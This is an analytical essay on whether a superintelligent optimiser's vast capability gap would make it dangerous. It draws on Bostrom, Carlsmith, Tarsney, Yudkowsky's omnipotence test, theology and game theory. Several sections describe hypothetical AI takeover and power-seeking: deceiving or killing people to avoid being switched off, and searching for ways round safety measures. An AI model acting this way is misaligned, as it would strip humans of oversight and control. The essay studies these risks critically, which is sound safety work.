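# Relative-power arguments about how dangerous a superintelligent optimiser would be

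## What is being compared and how the argument runs

A relative-power argument is an attempt to judge how dangerous an artificial mind would be from how far its abilities would exceed ours. Such arguments usually compare the machine and us to a god and mortals, a human and a beetle, or a chess engine and an amateur. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular introduction, uses the example of lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster than we are. Our only advantage over them is intelligence, yet we keep them in zoos. These comparisons all raise the question of whether the gap in ability would itself make the machine dangerous, or whether the danger comes from something else, such as what the stronger party wants.

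The argument has a short form and a longer one. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, records six chains from four speakers that rest only on the gap in intelligence. In these chains, a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so humans cannot control it or negotiate with it, and abuse or catastrophe follows. Another fourteen chains, from twelve speakers, start from a machine that is far more capable than humans and also has goals that do not include human survival. The short form looks incomplete because the ability to exploit someone is not a reason to do it, so the argument also needs a premise about goals to conclude that harm will follow.

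### Superintelligence, optimisers and agents

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect far above human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring the system to beat large, well-coordinated groups of experts, not just individuals. A program that surpasses everyone at only one game meets neither definition.

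An optimiser, or optimisation process, is anything that reliably pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high on some ordering. It need not have a mind, so natural selection counts, as does the procedure that adjusts a neural network's settings during training. An agent is an optimiser that represents goals and chooses actions to reach them. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay on how to quantify optimisation, says the two differ in how they handle uncertainty. Suppose five states of the world are ranked from A (worst) to E (best), and an agent must choose between two gambles: a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine the choice, because the agent also needs some idea of how much better E is than D. Natural selection doesn't make such choices, since mutations simply arise and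 some of them die out. Other commenters dispute whether the distinction is that clear.

The distinction matters because it is easy to require too many or too few capacities of the machine. According to *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a system can have goals in the relevant sense without consciousness, a model of itself, or a single stable aim, so long as it steers towards outcomes at all. That is close to the definition of a bare optimiser. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires more. The system must make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model must represent fairly accurately what the system would gain by having power over people. Talk of a machine's "reasons" to do something makes most sense for a system of Carlsmith's kind.

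### Measuring optimisation

If one optimiser can be stronger than another, it would help to have a number. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one. The calculation takes an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, by the optimiser's own lights, and some way of measuring the set of possible outcomes, which in the simplest case means counting them. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that came about, divide by the total, and turn the fraction into bits:

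optimisation power = log₂(1 / fraction of outcomes at least as good)

Somebody who gets the second best of eight outcomes has landed in the top quarter, which is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so a one-in-1,048,576 result is 20 bits, since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰. An omnipotent being choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes, exactly one of which it ranks best, would get that outcome and score 100 bits, the maximum possible for that set. If some outcomes are likelier than others to begin with, probabilities can replace counts. A score of 2 bits then means that the chance of doing at least this well without an optimiser was one in four.

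The figure depends heavily on the ordering. Suppose the same omnipotent being ranks half of the 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes joint best. It is just as powerful and still gets exactly what it wants, but it scores only 1 bit.

The score depends just as heavily on the set of outcomes. A shuffled pack of cards can lie in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so a person who sorts one into a single chosen order achieves roughly 226 bits, more than twice the score of the omnipotent being with its 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes. One early reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the number seemed to reflect mainly the size of the problem space. Another asked what distinguished it from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that by intelligence he meant *efficient* optimisation *across* domains, not raw bits in an arbitrary domain. Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that surroundings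 matter too. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a measure whose baseline is what would have happened anyway gives the same taco a different score in each place, and somebody has to decide what that baseline is.

The most serious problem for this question is that bits do not determine who would win a conflict. Suppose a toddler sits next to the person sorting cards and wants the pack in any order but the sorted one. Almost every arrangement satisfies the toddler, so the toddler's success scores almost zero bits. Yet a toddler who can reach the table will win. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes a measure of how much better or worse agents do than a reference agent at the same task. This helps with the arbitrary baseline, but it still measures how each agent performs alone rather than against an opponent.

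### Power, opposition and hostility

The card-sorter has a great deal of absolute power over the pack, meaning power to bring things about when nobody opposes it. Relative power is what a being can bring about when a particular party opposes it, so a being may have a great deal of it over one opponent and hardly any over another.

An example in Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows how much an agent's power can differ from its power relative to others. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful the wider the range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes, that it can bring about. In the example, some friends are ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and they are so meek that if any one of them asked for something else, the rest would agree. Each can therefore bring about any possible pizza with certainty, which Tarsney calls "absolute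 power", and no one's power reduces anyone else's. Once the friends want different toppings and stop deferring, one person has the power to get a pizza only if the others lack the power to prevent it, so the same abilities give them much less power.

Acting against opponents also takes skills that unopposed work, such as proving a theorem, does not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates solving technical problems from strategic competence, which includes anticipating how others will respond and adapting when the first move fails. A machine's record in mathematics or engineering is therefore mainly evidence of its absolute power. We need a further argument to show what it could do to people who were trying to stop it.

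Neither kind of power implies hostility. Parents have nearly complete power over a newborn and mostly use it to care for the child. A serious error in a system that runs something important can also do great damage without any plan against anybody. Carlsmith illustrates the contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to avoid being cleaned up. The relative-power argument concerns a capable agent that works against the people who want to stop it.

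### The argument in four premises and a conclusion

With those distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows. Lines 1 to 4 are its premises, and line 5 is the conclusion.

1. The optimiser would exceed us as some very powerful being exceeds those beneath it.
2. A gap of that size would give it control over outcomes despite our opposition.
3. Its goals need not include our welfare.
4. Most goals would give it reasons to take what we need.
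5. So we would probably lose what we value.

Carlsmith argues for the same conclusion from six premises, none of which relies on a comparison with gods or beetles. They are that people will be able to build planning, strategically aware systems by 2070, that they will have incentives to do so, that it will be hard to keep such systems from seeking power, that some will seek it, that this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He puts a probability on each premise, and his overall estimate was about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. He also requires less capability than premise 1 does. The systems need only outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and many systems together may do what no single one could. So someone could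 reject the comparisons and still worry. The comparisons are meant to provide a shorter argument, which goes directly from one large gap to loss of control.

Premise 2 is usually a claim about what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to override all opposition and determine the future. Bostrom (2012) suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* that the first superintelligence might gain such a lead and shape the future according to its own preferences. Other writers apply the idea to countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several of their claims, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a sufficient lead in AI would be militarily decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

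The advantage is entirely relative. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It also observes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may have to be safe from every later attack. Premise 2 is therefore stronger than a pessimist needs.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a single step in AI capability will give anyone a decisive advantage. Believers in such an advantage seem to assume that a system at some capability level N can overpower everyone who has only level N − 1. But progress may be too smooth for any one step to do this, and a rival who can steal the model may never fall far behind. This seems right for competing states, or at least the burden of proof is on the other side. The argument is weaker when the opponents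 are many steps behind, so how far it applies to humanity facing a level-N machine depends on whether people would have level N − 1 machines working reliably for them.

### What the machine would want

The standard support for premise 3 is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may be unable to have complicated motives, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

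Bostrom answers the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. He argues that even if there are moral facts, and even if fully grasping them would move anyone to act, a being could be superb at means-end reasoning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a clever and indifferent machine is impossible, but it doesn't show that such a machine is likely. Bostrom himself says that his orthogonality thesis leaves open how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

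Premise 3 contains only "need not", but the conclusion contains "probably", so the argument is missing a premise. Tarsney calls it "alignment difficulty", the claim that it is hard for makers to give an artificial agent the values they intend, or at least hard to be confident before deployment that they have succeeded. Carlsmith includes a premise for this, but the comparisons do not, and a gap in power of any size cannot replace it.

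Premise 4 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek the same means. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. This can apply even to agents with modest goals. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, if doing so had no downside for it. But the reasons depend on circumstances, and Bostrom warns that they become much harder to work out for an agent that may face others as powerful as itself.

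Tarsney formalises part of this argument. He represents ignorance of an agent's goals by assigning its values to outcomes at random, favouring none in advance, and asks which of two options the agent would be more likely to take. If one option leaves open everything the other does and something more, the agent is more likely to take it. If it widens the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to take it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and a four-outcome example based on his proof shows why such options are harder to compare. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and then face equal chances of the other three. The other lets it raise any one outcome's chance to one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally does better with the first option, because it can eliminate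 the risk of that outcome. An agent that cares about only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a half chance instead of a third. No ranking of these two options by power can predict the agent's choice without some knowledge of its goals, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power avoids this problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises a separate doubt about earlier theorems of this type, which describe optimal behaviour in particular models, whereas a trained system may not behave optimally.

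An agent that wants resources might buy them, so *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* accepts that ordinary convergence is not enough. The argument needs "catastrophic" convergence, in which most goals favour killing everyone if an easy and reliable way to do so exists. The paper supports this partly by appeal to relative power. Agents of similar strength have incentives to compromise and trade, while a much stronger agent can have an incentive to take the resources instead.

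Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, disputes that last step. He imagines a machine that is stronger than humanity, cares nothing for human welfare, and wants zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, the machine does better by trading. If they cannot punish it but can flee to a rival machine, it has to limit what it takes or lose the people who produce for it. If there is no rival, a patient machine still takes only part of what people make, as a sensible autocrat does, because people it ruined would produce nothing the next year. The worst outcome requires that the machine be short-sighted and that people can neither credibly threaten to punish it nor leave. This is a real objection to the view that power and indifference are enough to prove disaster. However, people are protected only as long as their output is worth more to the machine than what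 it could make itself with the land and energy they use, and a wide enough gap in ability might end that protection.

The comparisons with gods, animals and game-playing programs bear mainly on premises 1 and 2, which concern how large the gap would be and what it would allow the stronger side to do. They provide very little evidence about goals. The God of classical theism is perfectly good, and a chess engine is someone's opponent only because the rules of chess make it one. But the comparisons do bear indirectly on premise 4. Tarsney finds that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-total power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any set of goals. It may predict little in a world of many strong parties, where grabbing for power is risky and rules out other good things. Doubts about premises 1 and 2 should therefore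 also reduce confidence in premise 4.

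## The comparison with gods

A god is the extreme case of premise 1, because no being could exceed us by more than one that is omnipotent (able to bring about any possible outcome) and omniscient (aware of every truth). Nobody expects to build one, but the comparison simplifies the argument. Premise 2 holds by definition, since no opposition could make any difference to such a being, and any danger must therefore come from what it wants.

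### Unlimited power with fixed goals

An optimiser with little power can reach only a few outcomes, and it gets the one it ranks highest among them. If its power and knowledge grow without limit while its goals stay the same, more outcomes come within reach, until it can get the one it ranks highest of all. Our survival then depends on whether that outcome includes us. If the optimiser ranks some world without people even slightly above every world with them, we would not survive, because it would face no sacrifice, risk or resistance that could outweigh the small difference.

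Omnipotence changes premise 4. Bostrom expects most agents to seek things such as survival, technology and resources as means to other ends. An omnipotent being doesn't need means, so it could make paperclips without steel. Instrumental convergence therefore can't explain why such a being would be dangerous, and the argument has to rest on its goal itself.

Some goals are incompatible with human survival, such as making every atom on Earth part of a paperclip. Other goals can be met whether or not people survive. Suppose an omniscient being wants a box containing exactly 32 paperclips and cares about nothing else. Because it is omniscient, it never has to recheck the count. An enormous number of possible worlds contain such a box, and the being ranks them all equally, though a few have thriving people and most have nobody at all. If it changes no more than it has to, we might never notice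 the box. If it picks at random among all the arrangements of matter that include the box, we almost certainly die, because hardly any of them contain a living person. To predict what happens to us under a goal like this, we would have to know both what the being wants and how it chooses between outcomes it likes equally.

### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky turned the limiting case into a rule for designers. They should consider what would happen if their AI suddenly knew all facts and could directly bring about any outcome. If the result would be catastrophic, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely it is that the AI will ever have such power. The AI passes if it would stay harmless or fail safely, for instance by stopping to ask its users what to do. Yudkowsky compared this to NASA finding that an alignment of four planets would crash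 a rocket's software and blow up its engines. The engineers would conclude that the program had a serious fault, even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years.

The rule counts against having programmers watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one, because that plan fails if the AI gains power faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI detect a new capability and pause until someone approves its use. He would also have it choose only from kinds of plans that people have approved, instead of from everything they haven't forbidden, so that suddenly gaining many new options changes nothing. He considers it a bug if an AI searches for a way round its safety measures at all, even if everyone is sure the search will find nothing. Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, are only a second line of defence.

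The test is attractive partly because it doesn't rely on premise 1. Designers don't have to predict how far the machine will surpass them, because they aim for a design that is safe regardless.

Failing the test shows that we are safe from a system only because it is weak or ignorant. It doesn't show that the system will hurt anyone with the power it actually has. A robot vacuum cleaner whose only goal is to minimise dust would get rid of people if it had unlimited power, because they shed skin, but it is harmless when all it has is wheels and a brush.

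Passing the omnipotence test also doesn't show that an AI's goals are safe, since an AI that shuts itself down whenever something odd happens will pass whatever its goals are. Nor does passing guarantee safety at lower levels of power, because a being that can do anything has no need to push people aside, whereas a merely strong one may. Yudkowsky covers this gap by asking that the AI stay harmless "no matter what new capability or knowledge is gained". This is harder to meet than safety under omnipotence alone, but it seems to be the right requirement.

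In a comment on the entry on Arbital, a reference site, someone named Paul doubted that the test is always worth passing. He had in mind an AI built from many subsystems, or a world with many AIs, where one becomes omniscient and the others do not. He didn't expect such a large gap to open without the AI systems noticing. He was also unconvinced by the argument that if a design fails when the gap is large enough, nobody should trust it when the gap is small, because designers can sometimes say fairly precisely how small the gap must be. Someone replied that the design should then detect when one part gets too far ahead, and either limit that part or suspend the whole system.

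Paul has a point, since engineers routinely work within tolerances, and no one calls it a bug that a bridge would collapse under an infinite load. But a bridge doesn't search for the load that would break it, whereas a system might search for harmful options. The case for the test is strongest when only the system's present limits stop it from finding any, particularly if its designers are unsure what those limits are.

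### Whether goodness comes with knowledge

The limiting case holds goals fixed while power and knowledge grow. Traditional religious thought does not separate goals from power and knowledge in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Western Concepts of God* defines theism as belief in a creator and sustainer of the universe who is unlimited in knowledge, power, presence and moral perfection. If moral perfection came with the other attributes, a machine might become safer as it approached omniscience. Under the orthogonality thesis, there is no such connection.

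The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues in *God's Moral Goodness* (2022) that an omnipotent person would always do the best action when there is one. He starts from the idea that a truly omnipotent person would have no inclinations that he had not chosen, and so would choose what to do only on the basis of what he knew about each action, including how good or bad it was. Swinburne adds that nobody can believe an action to be good without having some motivation to do it, and that believing one action better than another brings a stronger motivation. People often act against such beliefs because they give in to non-rational inclinations, but an omnipotent person has none to give in to. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), reports Swinburne's view as the claim that omniscience may imply perfect benevolence. Danaher has some sympathy with it because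 he thinks that, if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and act on them.

Even if Swinburne is right about God, his argument doesn't carry over to a machine. It depends on God having no inclinations he didn't choose, and nobody made Swinburne's God or gave him a goal to protect. Training does give a machine unchosen inclinations. A very powerful machine might be able to delete them, but it would use its existing goals to decide whether to, and most goals are better served if the machine keeps them.

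Another defence of the connection is that moral knowledge would override whatever goals training had produced. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a machine able to take over the world would have to know a good deal of mathematics and logic. If it can work out truths of that kind, which are not facts about the physical world, it should be able to work out moral truths as well. The essay also gives little weight to how easily we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. We can just as easily imagine someone who rejects evolution but reasons superbly about everything else, and being able to imagine him tells us little about how reasoning works.

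Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) calls this line of thought the motivating belief objection and discusses three of Bostrom's replies. A machine's final goals might be strong enough to override any moral belief. Skill at getting what one wants might not require true moral beliefs. Or the machine might have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Danaher finds the second reply the hardest to defeat, and for an ordinary superintelligence that seems right. But it doesn't work for an omniscient being, which knows every moral truth if there are any. The third reply also looks doubtful for such a being, since it is hard to see how something could know everything and believe nothing. The comparison with gods therefore makes the objection stronger. Defenders of orthogonality are left with the first reply, with the view, which goes back to David Hume, that beliefs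 alone never move anyone to act, or with a denial that moral truths exist.

Any of these would be enough, and human behaviour gives the first two some support. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), mentions people who accept that they should give their money away and don't. He distinguishes two versions of the belief in objective moral truths. On the stronger version, reason both reveals the good and makes us pursue it, which suggests that aliens and AIs will agree with us about morality as they would about arithmetic. On the weaker version, they will know what is good but may not care, as the demons of Christian tradition know God and rebel. Carlsmith doubts the stronger version, which is the only one that would make a powerful machine safe. Swinburne could answer that people fail to act on their moral beliefs only because of their inclinations, but a trained machine would have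 inclinations too.

Danaher thinks the dispute is too uncertain to settle and advises people to proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were true, given what is at stake. This is a sensible rule for AI developers, but it isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would want, so it shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the danger.

Even if goodness did follow from knowledge, we might not like the result. Swinburne's God permits suffering where it is logically necessary for some greater good. Mark Murphy, as Swinburne reports him, holds that a perfect being would be so unlike us that we have little reason to expect its obligations to resemble ours. Murphy (2022) defends that view against Swinburne's criticism in *God is not Best-Acting*. If Murphy is right, even a proof that superintelligence must be morally perfect would not show that it would look after us. Law (2010), in *The evil-god challenge*,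 asks believers to explain why an omnipotent, omniscient and all-good god is a much more reasonable hypothesis than an all-evil one. Unless an argument like Swinburne's succeeds, power and knowledge alone don't make the good god more likely.

### Whether the survivors of great power are benevolent

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon writer who expects humanity to acquire godlike technology, argues in *Evil Gods will rise and fall they must* (2013) that beings powerful enough to create worlds are probably more benevolent than we are. He reasons that to get that far, they must have lived for a long time with technology that could have destroyed them, and that less benevolent beings would mostly have died out on the way.

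To illustrate the inference with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 civilisations acquire dangerous technology and 200 of them are benevolent. Half of the benevolent ones survive, but only 5% of the others do. That leaves 100 benevolent survivors and 40 others, so about 71% of the old powers are benevolent. However, a power that has only just arisen still has the original 20% chance of being benevolent. A machine we had built ourselves would be like the new power, since it wouldn't have survived anything yet.

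It is also unclear whether survival selects for benevolence. A civilisation with terrible weapons survives if its members refrain from using them on one another. But this restraint is between parties who can hurt each other, so it is little evidence of how they would treat anyone too weak to retaliate. A single machine has no fellow citizens to fight, so it could survive without even that restraint. Selection may even work against benevolence. Carlsmith discusses Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", which describes competition as a process that rewards whoever gives up goodness for power. Carlsmith notes that this depends on how big a disadvantage goodness is, and on how well very intelligent beings can coordinate to avoid such contests.

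Cannon's second argument is about goals. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), he says that logic and physics rule out a great many goals because those goals undermine themselves, so no highly intelligent being could keep them for long. He thinks the exceptions Bostrom himself allows are enough to defeat the thesis as Bostrom states it. Strictly speaking, Cannon may be right. But a wish for paperclips doesn't undermine itself, and if anything it gives a machine reasons to stay alive and intelligent. Removing the self-defeating goals leaves plenty of stable ones that have nothing to do with human welfare.

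Cannon accepts that evil superintelligence may arise from time to time, and that the goals of possible minds could vary far more than our experience of people and animals suggests. In his reading of Mormon scripture, good powers keep a general advantage over evil ones but never destroy them, which would still leave room for some very bad periods.

### Whether capability and goodness must conflict

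Barta's draft paper *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence* (2023) argues that no machine could have all three properties of a godlike superintelligence, which is nearly the opposite of what Swinburne and Cannon believe. Such a machine would be as capable, as knowledgeable and as well aligned with human ethics as physics allows. Barta adapts these "Tri-Opti" properties from the three attributes that theists give to God, which are unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and perfect goodness. He uses "optimal" versions because a physical machine can't be unlimited.

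The argument relies on the Pareto frontier, an idea from engineering and economics. A design is on the frontier if nobody can improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. For example, a designer might be able to make a car on the frontier faster only by accepting higher fuel consumption. If capability and alignment trade off like this, the most capable possible machine is not the best aligned one. Barta recognises an exception, which he calls the trivial case, where the same design is best in both respects. He thinks we should assume that this case does not hold until someone proves that it does. Showing that capability and alignment never conflict would require checking every possible gain in capability, whereas a single counterexample is enough to show that they sometimes do.

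He also describes four ways a conflict might arise. The last piece of possible knowledge might require an experiment that destroys the experimenter. A machine might learn that there are no moral truths and drop its morals. Benevolent activities might disappear because efficient new technologies put them at too great a disadvantage. Or a machine might decide that morality is only for beings of roughly equal strength, and stop applying it once it had no equals. Barta gives each of these some credence because nobody can strictly disprove any of them, and only one has to happen for a conflict to arise.

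The argument fails in several places. Barta's definition says that two properties cannot *necessarily* both be optimal, which leaves open that they can be, so it doesn't prove that there is a trade-off. One counterexample would establish a conflict, but that only shows how easy a conflict would be to prove if there were one. The four scenarios don't establish a conflict either. If each had an independent 2% chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be about 8%. Some of them also need further support. For example, a machine that gives up its goals on learning that no moral truths exist must have been relying on a belief in such truths, and a machine with goals of the kind Bostrom describes would not be. Barta's comparisons with other technologies don't help much. No process makes a material 100% pure and no engine is 100% efficient, but these are limits on a single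 quantity, not conflicts between two.

A more basic problem is that a safe machine doesn't have to be optimal. Suppose making a machine trustworthy reduced its capability by 1%. Barta would be right that it wasn't the most capable machine possible, but it might still cure diseases without hurting anyone. To show that alignment is hopeless, he would have to show that every machine above some dangerous level of capability falls below the level of alignment we need, which is a much stronger claim than that there is a trade-off somewhere at the frontier.

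### Why a limited god may be worse

The theological literature gives a reason to doubt that a more powerful being with the wrong goals is always more dangerous. Mawson (2005), in *Freedom, human and divine*, finds four reasons why people fall short of perfect goodness: limited time or resources, unreasonable desires, ignorance and selfishness. His example is a tutor who would like to be in the pub. The tutor might not offer extra tutorials because the pubs would close before he had finished. He might miss a tutorial that he owes because he can't resist a drink, has forgotten the tutorial, or has decided that he would enjoy the pub more. Someone with unlimited power could teach every tutorial and still get to the pub.

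Mawson concludes that an omnipotent and omniscient being would never have a reason to do wrong, because it could get anything it wanted by acceptable means and would know this. The ability to do wrong is sometimes useful to us, but it would be a liability for God, just as the ability to ruin a dinner by accident is for a cook.

Part of this argument depends on Mawson's assumption that anyone who recognises an act as wrong thereby has a reason to avoid it. The orthogonality thesis denies this, and a machine that wants only paperclips may have no such reason. The rest of the argument still holds. An omnipotent paperclip maximiser would have no instrumental reason to hurt us, though it would have no reason to care about us either.

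Unlike an omnipotent god, a strong but limited being has reasons to deceive, weaken or kill people, because they might switch it off, build a rival to it, or occupy land that it wants for power stations. As a machine's power grows from nothing, the danger probably rises at first, because the machine becomes able to act on these reasons. Part of the danger may then disappear as the reasons do. This is not very reassuring, because the reasons disappear only close to omnipotence, and physics would keep any real machine far from that.

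It also matters whether the being's goal has an upper limit. Danaher quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This is a reason to kill people only if the machine is short of atoms. If it wants as many paperclips as possible and can create matter without limit, no outcome is best, because it could always make more. Swinburne makes the same point about God, who could always create more stars. Such a being could put additional paperclips somewhere else, so it would not need to remove us to make room.

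If physics fixes the amount of matter, even total control doesn't abolish scarcity. The eight billion people alive today contain roughly 6 × 10³⁷ atoms, which is about one part in two trillion of the Earth. A pure paperclip maximiser would still take them, because it could make slightly more paperclips and taking the atoms would use almost none of its resources. But a being that gave human lives even a little weight could spare our bodies while giving up very little, though it would give up more by leaving us the farmland and sunlight we need. Carlsmith notes that an agent has much less to gain from ruling the universe if extra resources quickly become less valuable to it, or if it cares only about a limited period. So the most dangerous case on this list is a being that controls everything in a finite universe and always wants more, which doesn't quite match the God of the philosophers.

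The gods of Greek myth may be a better guide to the machines somebody might actually build, though they aren't much like a superintelligent optimiser either. Patheos' *The Divine Attributes of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on a religion website, suggests that a superintelligence would resemble the gods of Athens and Rome more than the God of monotheism. Those gods were powerful and temperamental, but people could appease them. The post adds that the Greeks sacrificed to their gods partly out of fear and partly because they wanted things from them. We want things from AI too, which is one reason we might keep building it despite the risks.

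Greek gods were also limited and had rivals. Two omnipotent beings could hardly quarrel in the same way, since if they wanted incompatible things, at least one of them would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists whether two could exist together at all as an open puzzle. Rivalry among the Greek gods both helped and harmed humans. When Zeus kept fire from humans, Prometheus stole it for them. When Hades carried off Demeter's daughter, Demeter stopped the crops from growing, and humanity nearly starved because of a dispute it had no part in. In the Homeric hymn that tells this story, Zeus stepped in, and people survived partly because the gods still wanted their sacrifices. A limited superintelligence with rivals might have similar reasons to bargain with us, but also reasons to hurt us that an omnipotent being would lack.

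### Distrust of every powerful being

If goodness doesn't come with power or knowledge, one might conclude that nobody should ever have a god's power. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) takes this idea further than most people who worry about AI would like. It begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values could still be almost worthless. For example, a machine that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single wonderful experience, repeated for ever.

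The general argument is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what we care about once people optimise hard enough for it. In everyday situations, two slightly different sets of values favour much the same things. For example, a utilitarian and a devout believer both approve of giving to charity. But a very powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of outcomes, including extremely strange ones, where the two sets of values may favour different things. The best outcome by the slightly wrong values might then be no better, by the right ones, than an outcome picked at random. This is a reason to think danger rises with power even when the machine's goals are nearly right.

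Carlsmith asks why the argument should apply only to machines. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition or a life of simulated pleasure, both of which Yudkowsky counts as disasters. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible and might prefer an empty universe. The two groups agree about a great deal today, but with a god's power they would create opposite worlds. By this reasoning, nearly everybody would be as bad as a paperclip maximiser from nearly everybody else's point of view. Even your future self would be a threat, since reading a book might change your values a little, so the only safe ruler would be you as you are at this moment.

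Carlsmith does not believe this, and he doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. He uses it to challenge the premises, several of which he thinks are questionable. One of his reasons comes from Katja Grace, who compares values with faces. Faces could also be called fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Whether fragility matters depends on the kinds of mistakes that training produces. Carlsmith also thinks that a great many people, even with total power over the future, would produce something far better than paperclips.

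Carlsmith puts more weight on why anyone should have godlike power. People have never agreed exactly about what is good. They live together partly because laws, incentives and checks stop any one person from deciding everything, so they have rarely had to find out what their neighbours would do with such power. On this view, the problem of AI is at least partly about the balance of power, and we might not want any being, human or artificial, to be omnipotent. But Carlsmith doesn't think a balance is enough, because somebody who cares about good things also has to hold some of the power. A world divided between a staple maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser has no dictator, but it may still have no place for people if they are too weak to defend themselves and have nothing to trade.

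One reader of the essay agreed that we would probably fare badly if every powerful being were indifferent to us, but rejected the stronger claim, often made alongside it, that each new powerful being with different values makes our position worse. If people's values really differ as much as the argument supposes, that claim would make ordinary population growth a disaster. Each of us has a smaller share of the world's power among 8 billion people than among 800 million, but the reader doubts that the smaller population would be better for any of us, even from a selfish point of view. This seems right, and it shows that a fall in relative power is not in itself a harm. The newcomers also produce things, trade, and compete with one another. The reader grants that it could go badly if they were warlike or formed a coalition against everyone else. An omnipotent being wouldn't need a coalition,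 so the objection is much weaker against that limiting case than against a general suspicion of powerful strangers.

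## What knowing everything is worth in a game

An omnipotent being wins any contest by definition, but omniscience alone guarantees much less. Knowing more doesn't hurt someone acting alone, who can ignore a fact that turns out to be useless. It also doesn't hurt in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If I always know what you are about to play in rock-paper-scissors, I will beat you every time. But where both sides can lose, a player who can foresee the opponent's moves may do worse because the opponent knows this.

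Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University, has studied games between people and a "superior being" in several books, from *Superior Beings* (1983) to *Divine Games* (2018).

### The paradox of omniscience

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and neither wants to crash. Brams (2001) calls Chicken the usual model for players on a collision course in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, though he has argued that another game fits the 1962 crisis better. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the superior being's rank first and the human's second.

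| | Human swerves | Human drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Being swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Being drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither driver can foresee what the other will do, neither has a choice that is best in every case. Driving straight is better if the other driver swerves, but otherwise swerving is better.

Suppose the being can foresee the human's choice, and the human knows this. If the human swerves, the being will drive straight, which leaves the human with 2. If the human drives straight, the being will swerve, since it prefers 2 to 1. So the human drives straight and gets 4, while the all-knowing being gets 2. Brams (1983) calls this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*.

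The being's foresight can hurt it only if the human knows about it. If the human doesn't know, the being can make the best reply to whatever the human is going to do, and will do at least as well as it would by guessing. Once the human knows, the human is in the position of someone who moves first. A driver can get the same advantage over an ordinary opponent by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but against a perfect predictor the driver only has to decide not to swerve.

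There are 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams finds that only Chicken and five others allow the full paradox, where the human gets their best outcome and the being does not get its own. In two more, the human gets only their second-best outcome but still does better than the being, and there is another outcome that both would prefer. The paradox may still be common in practice, because the count doesn't measure how often real conflicts take each form.

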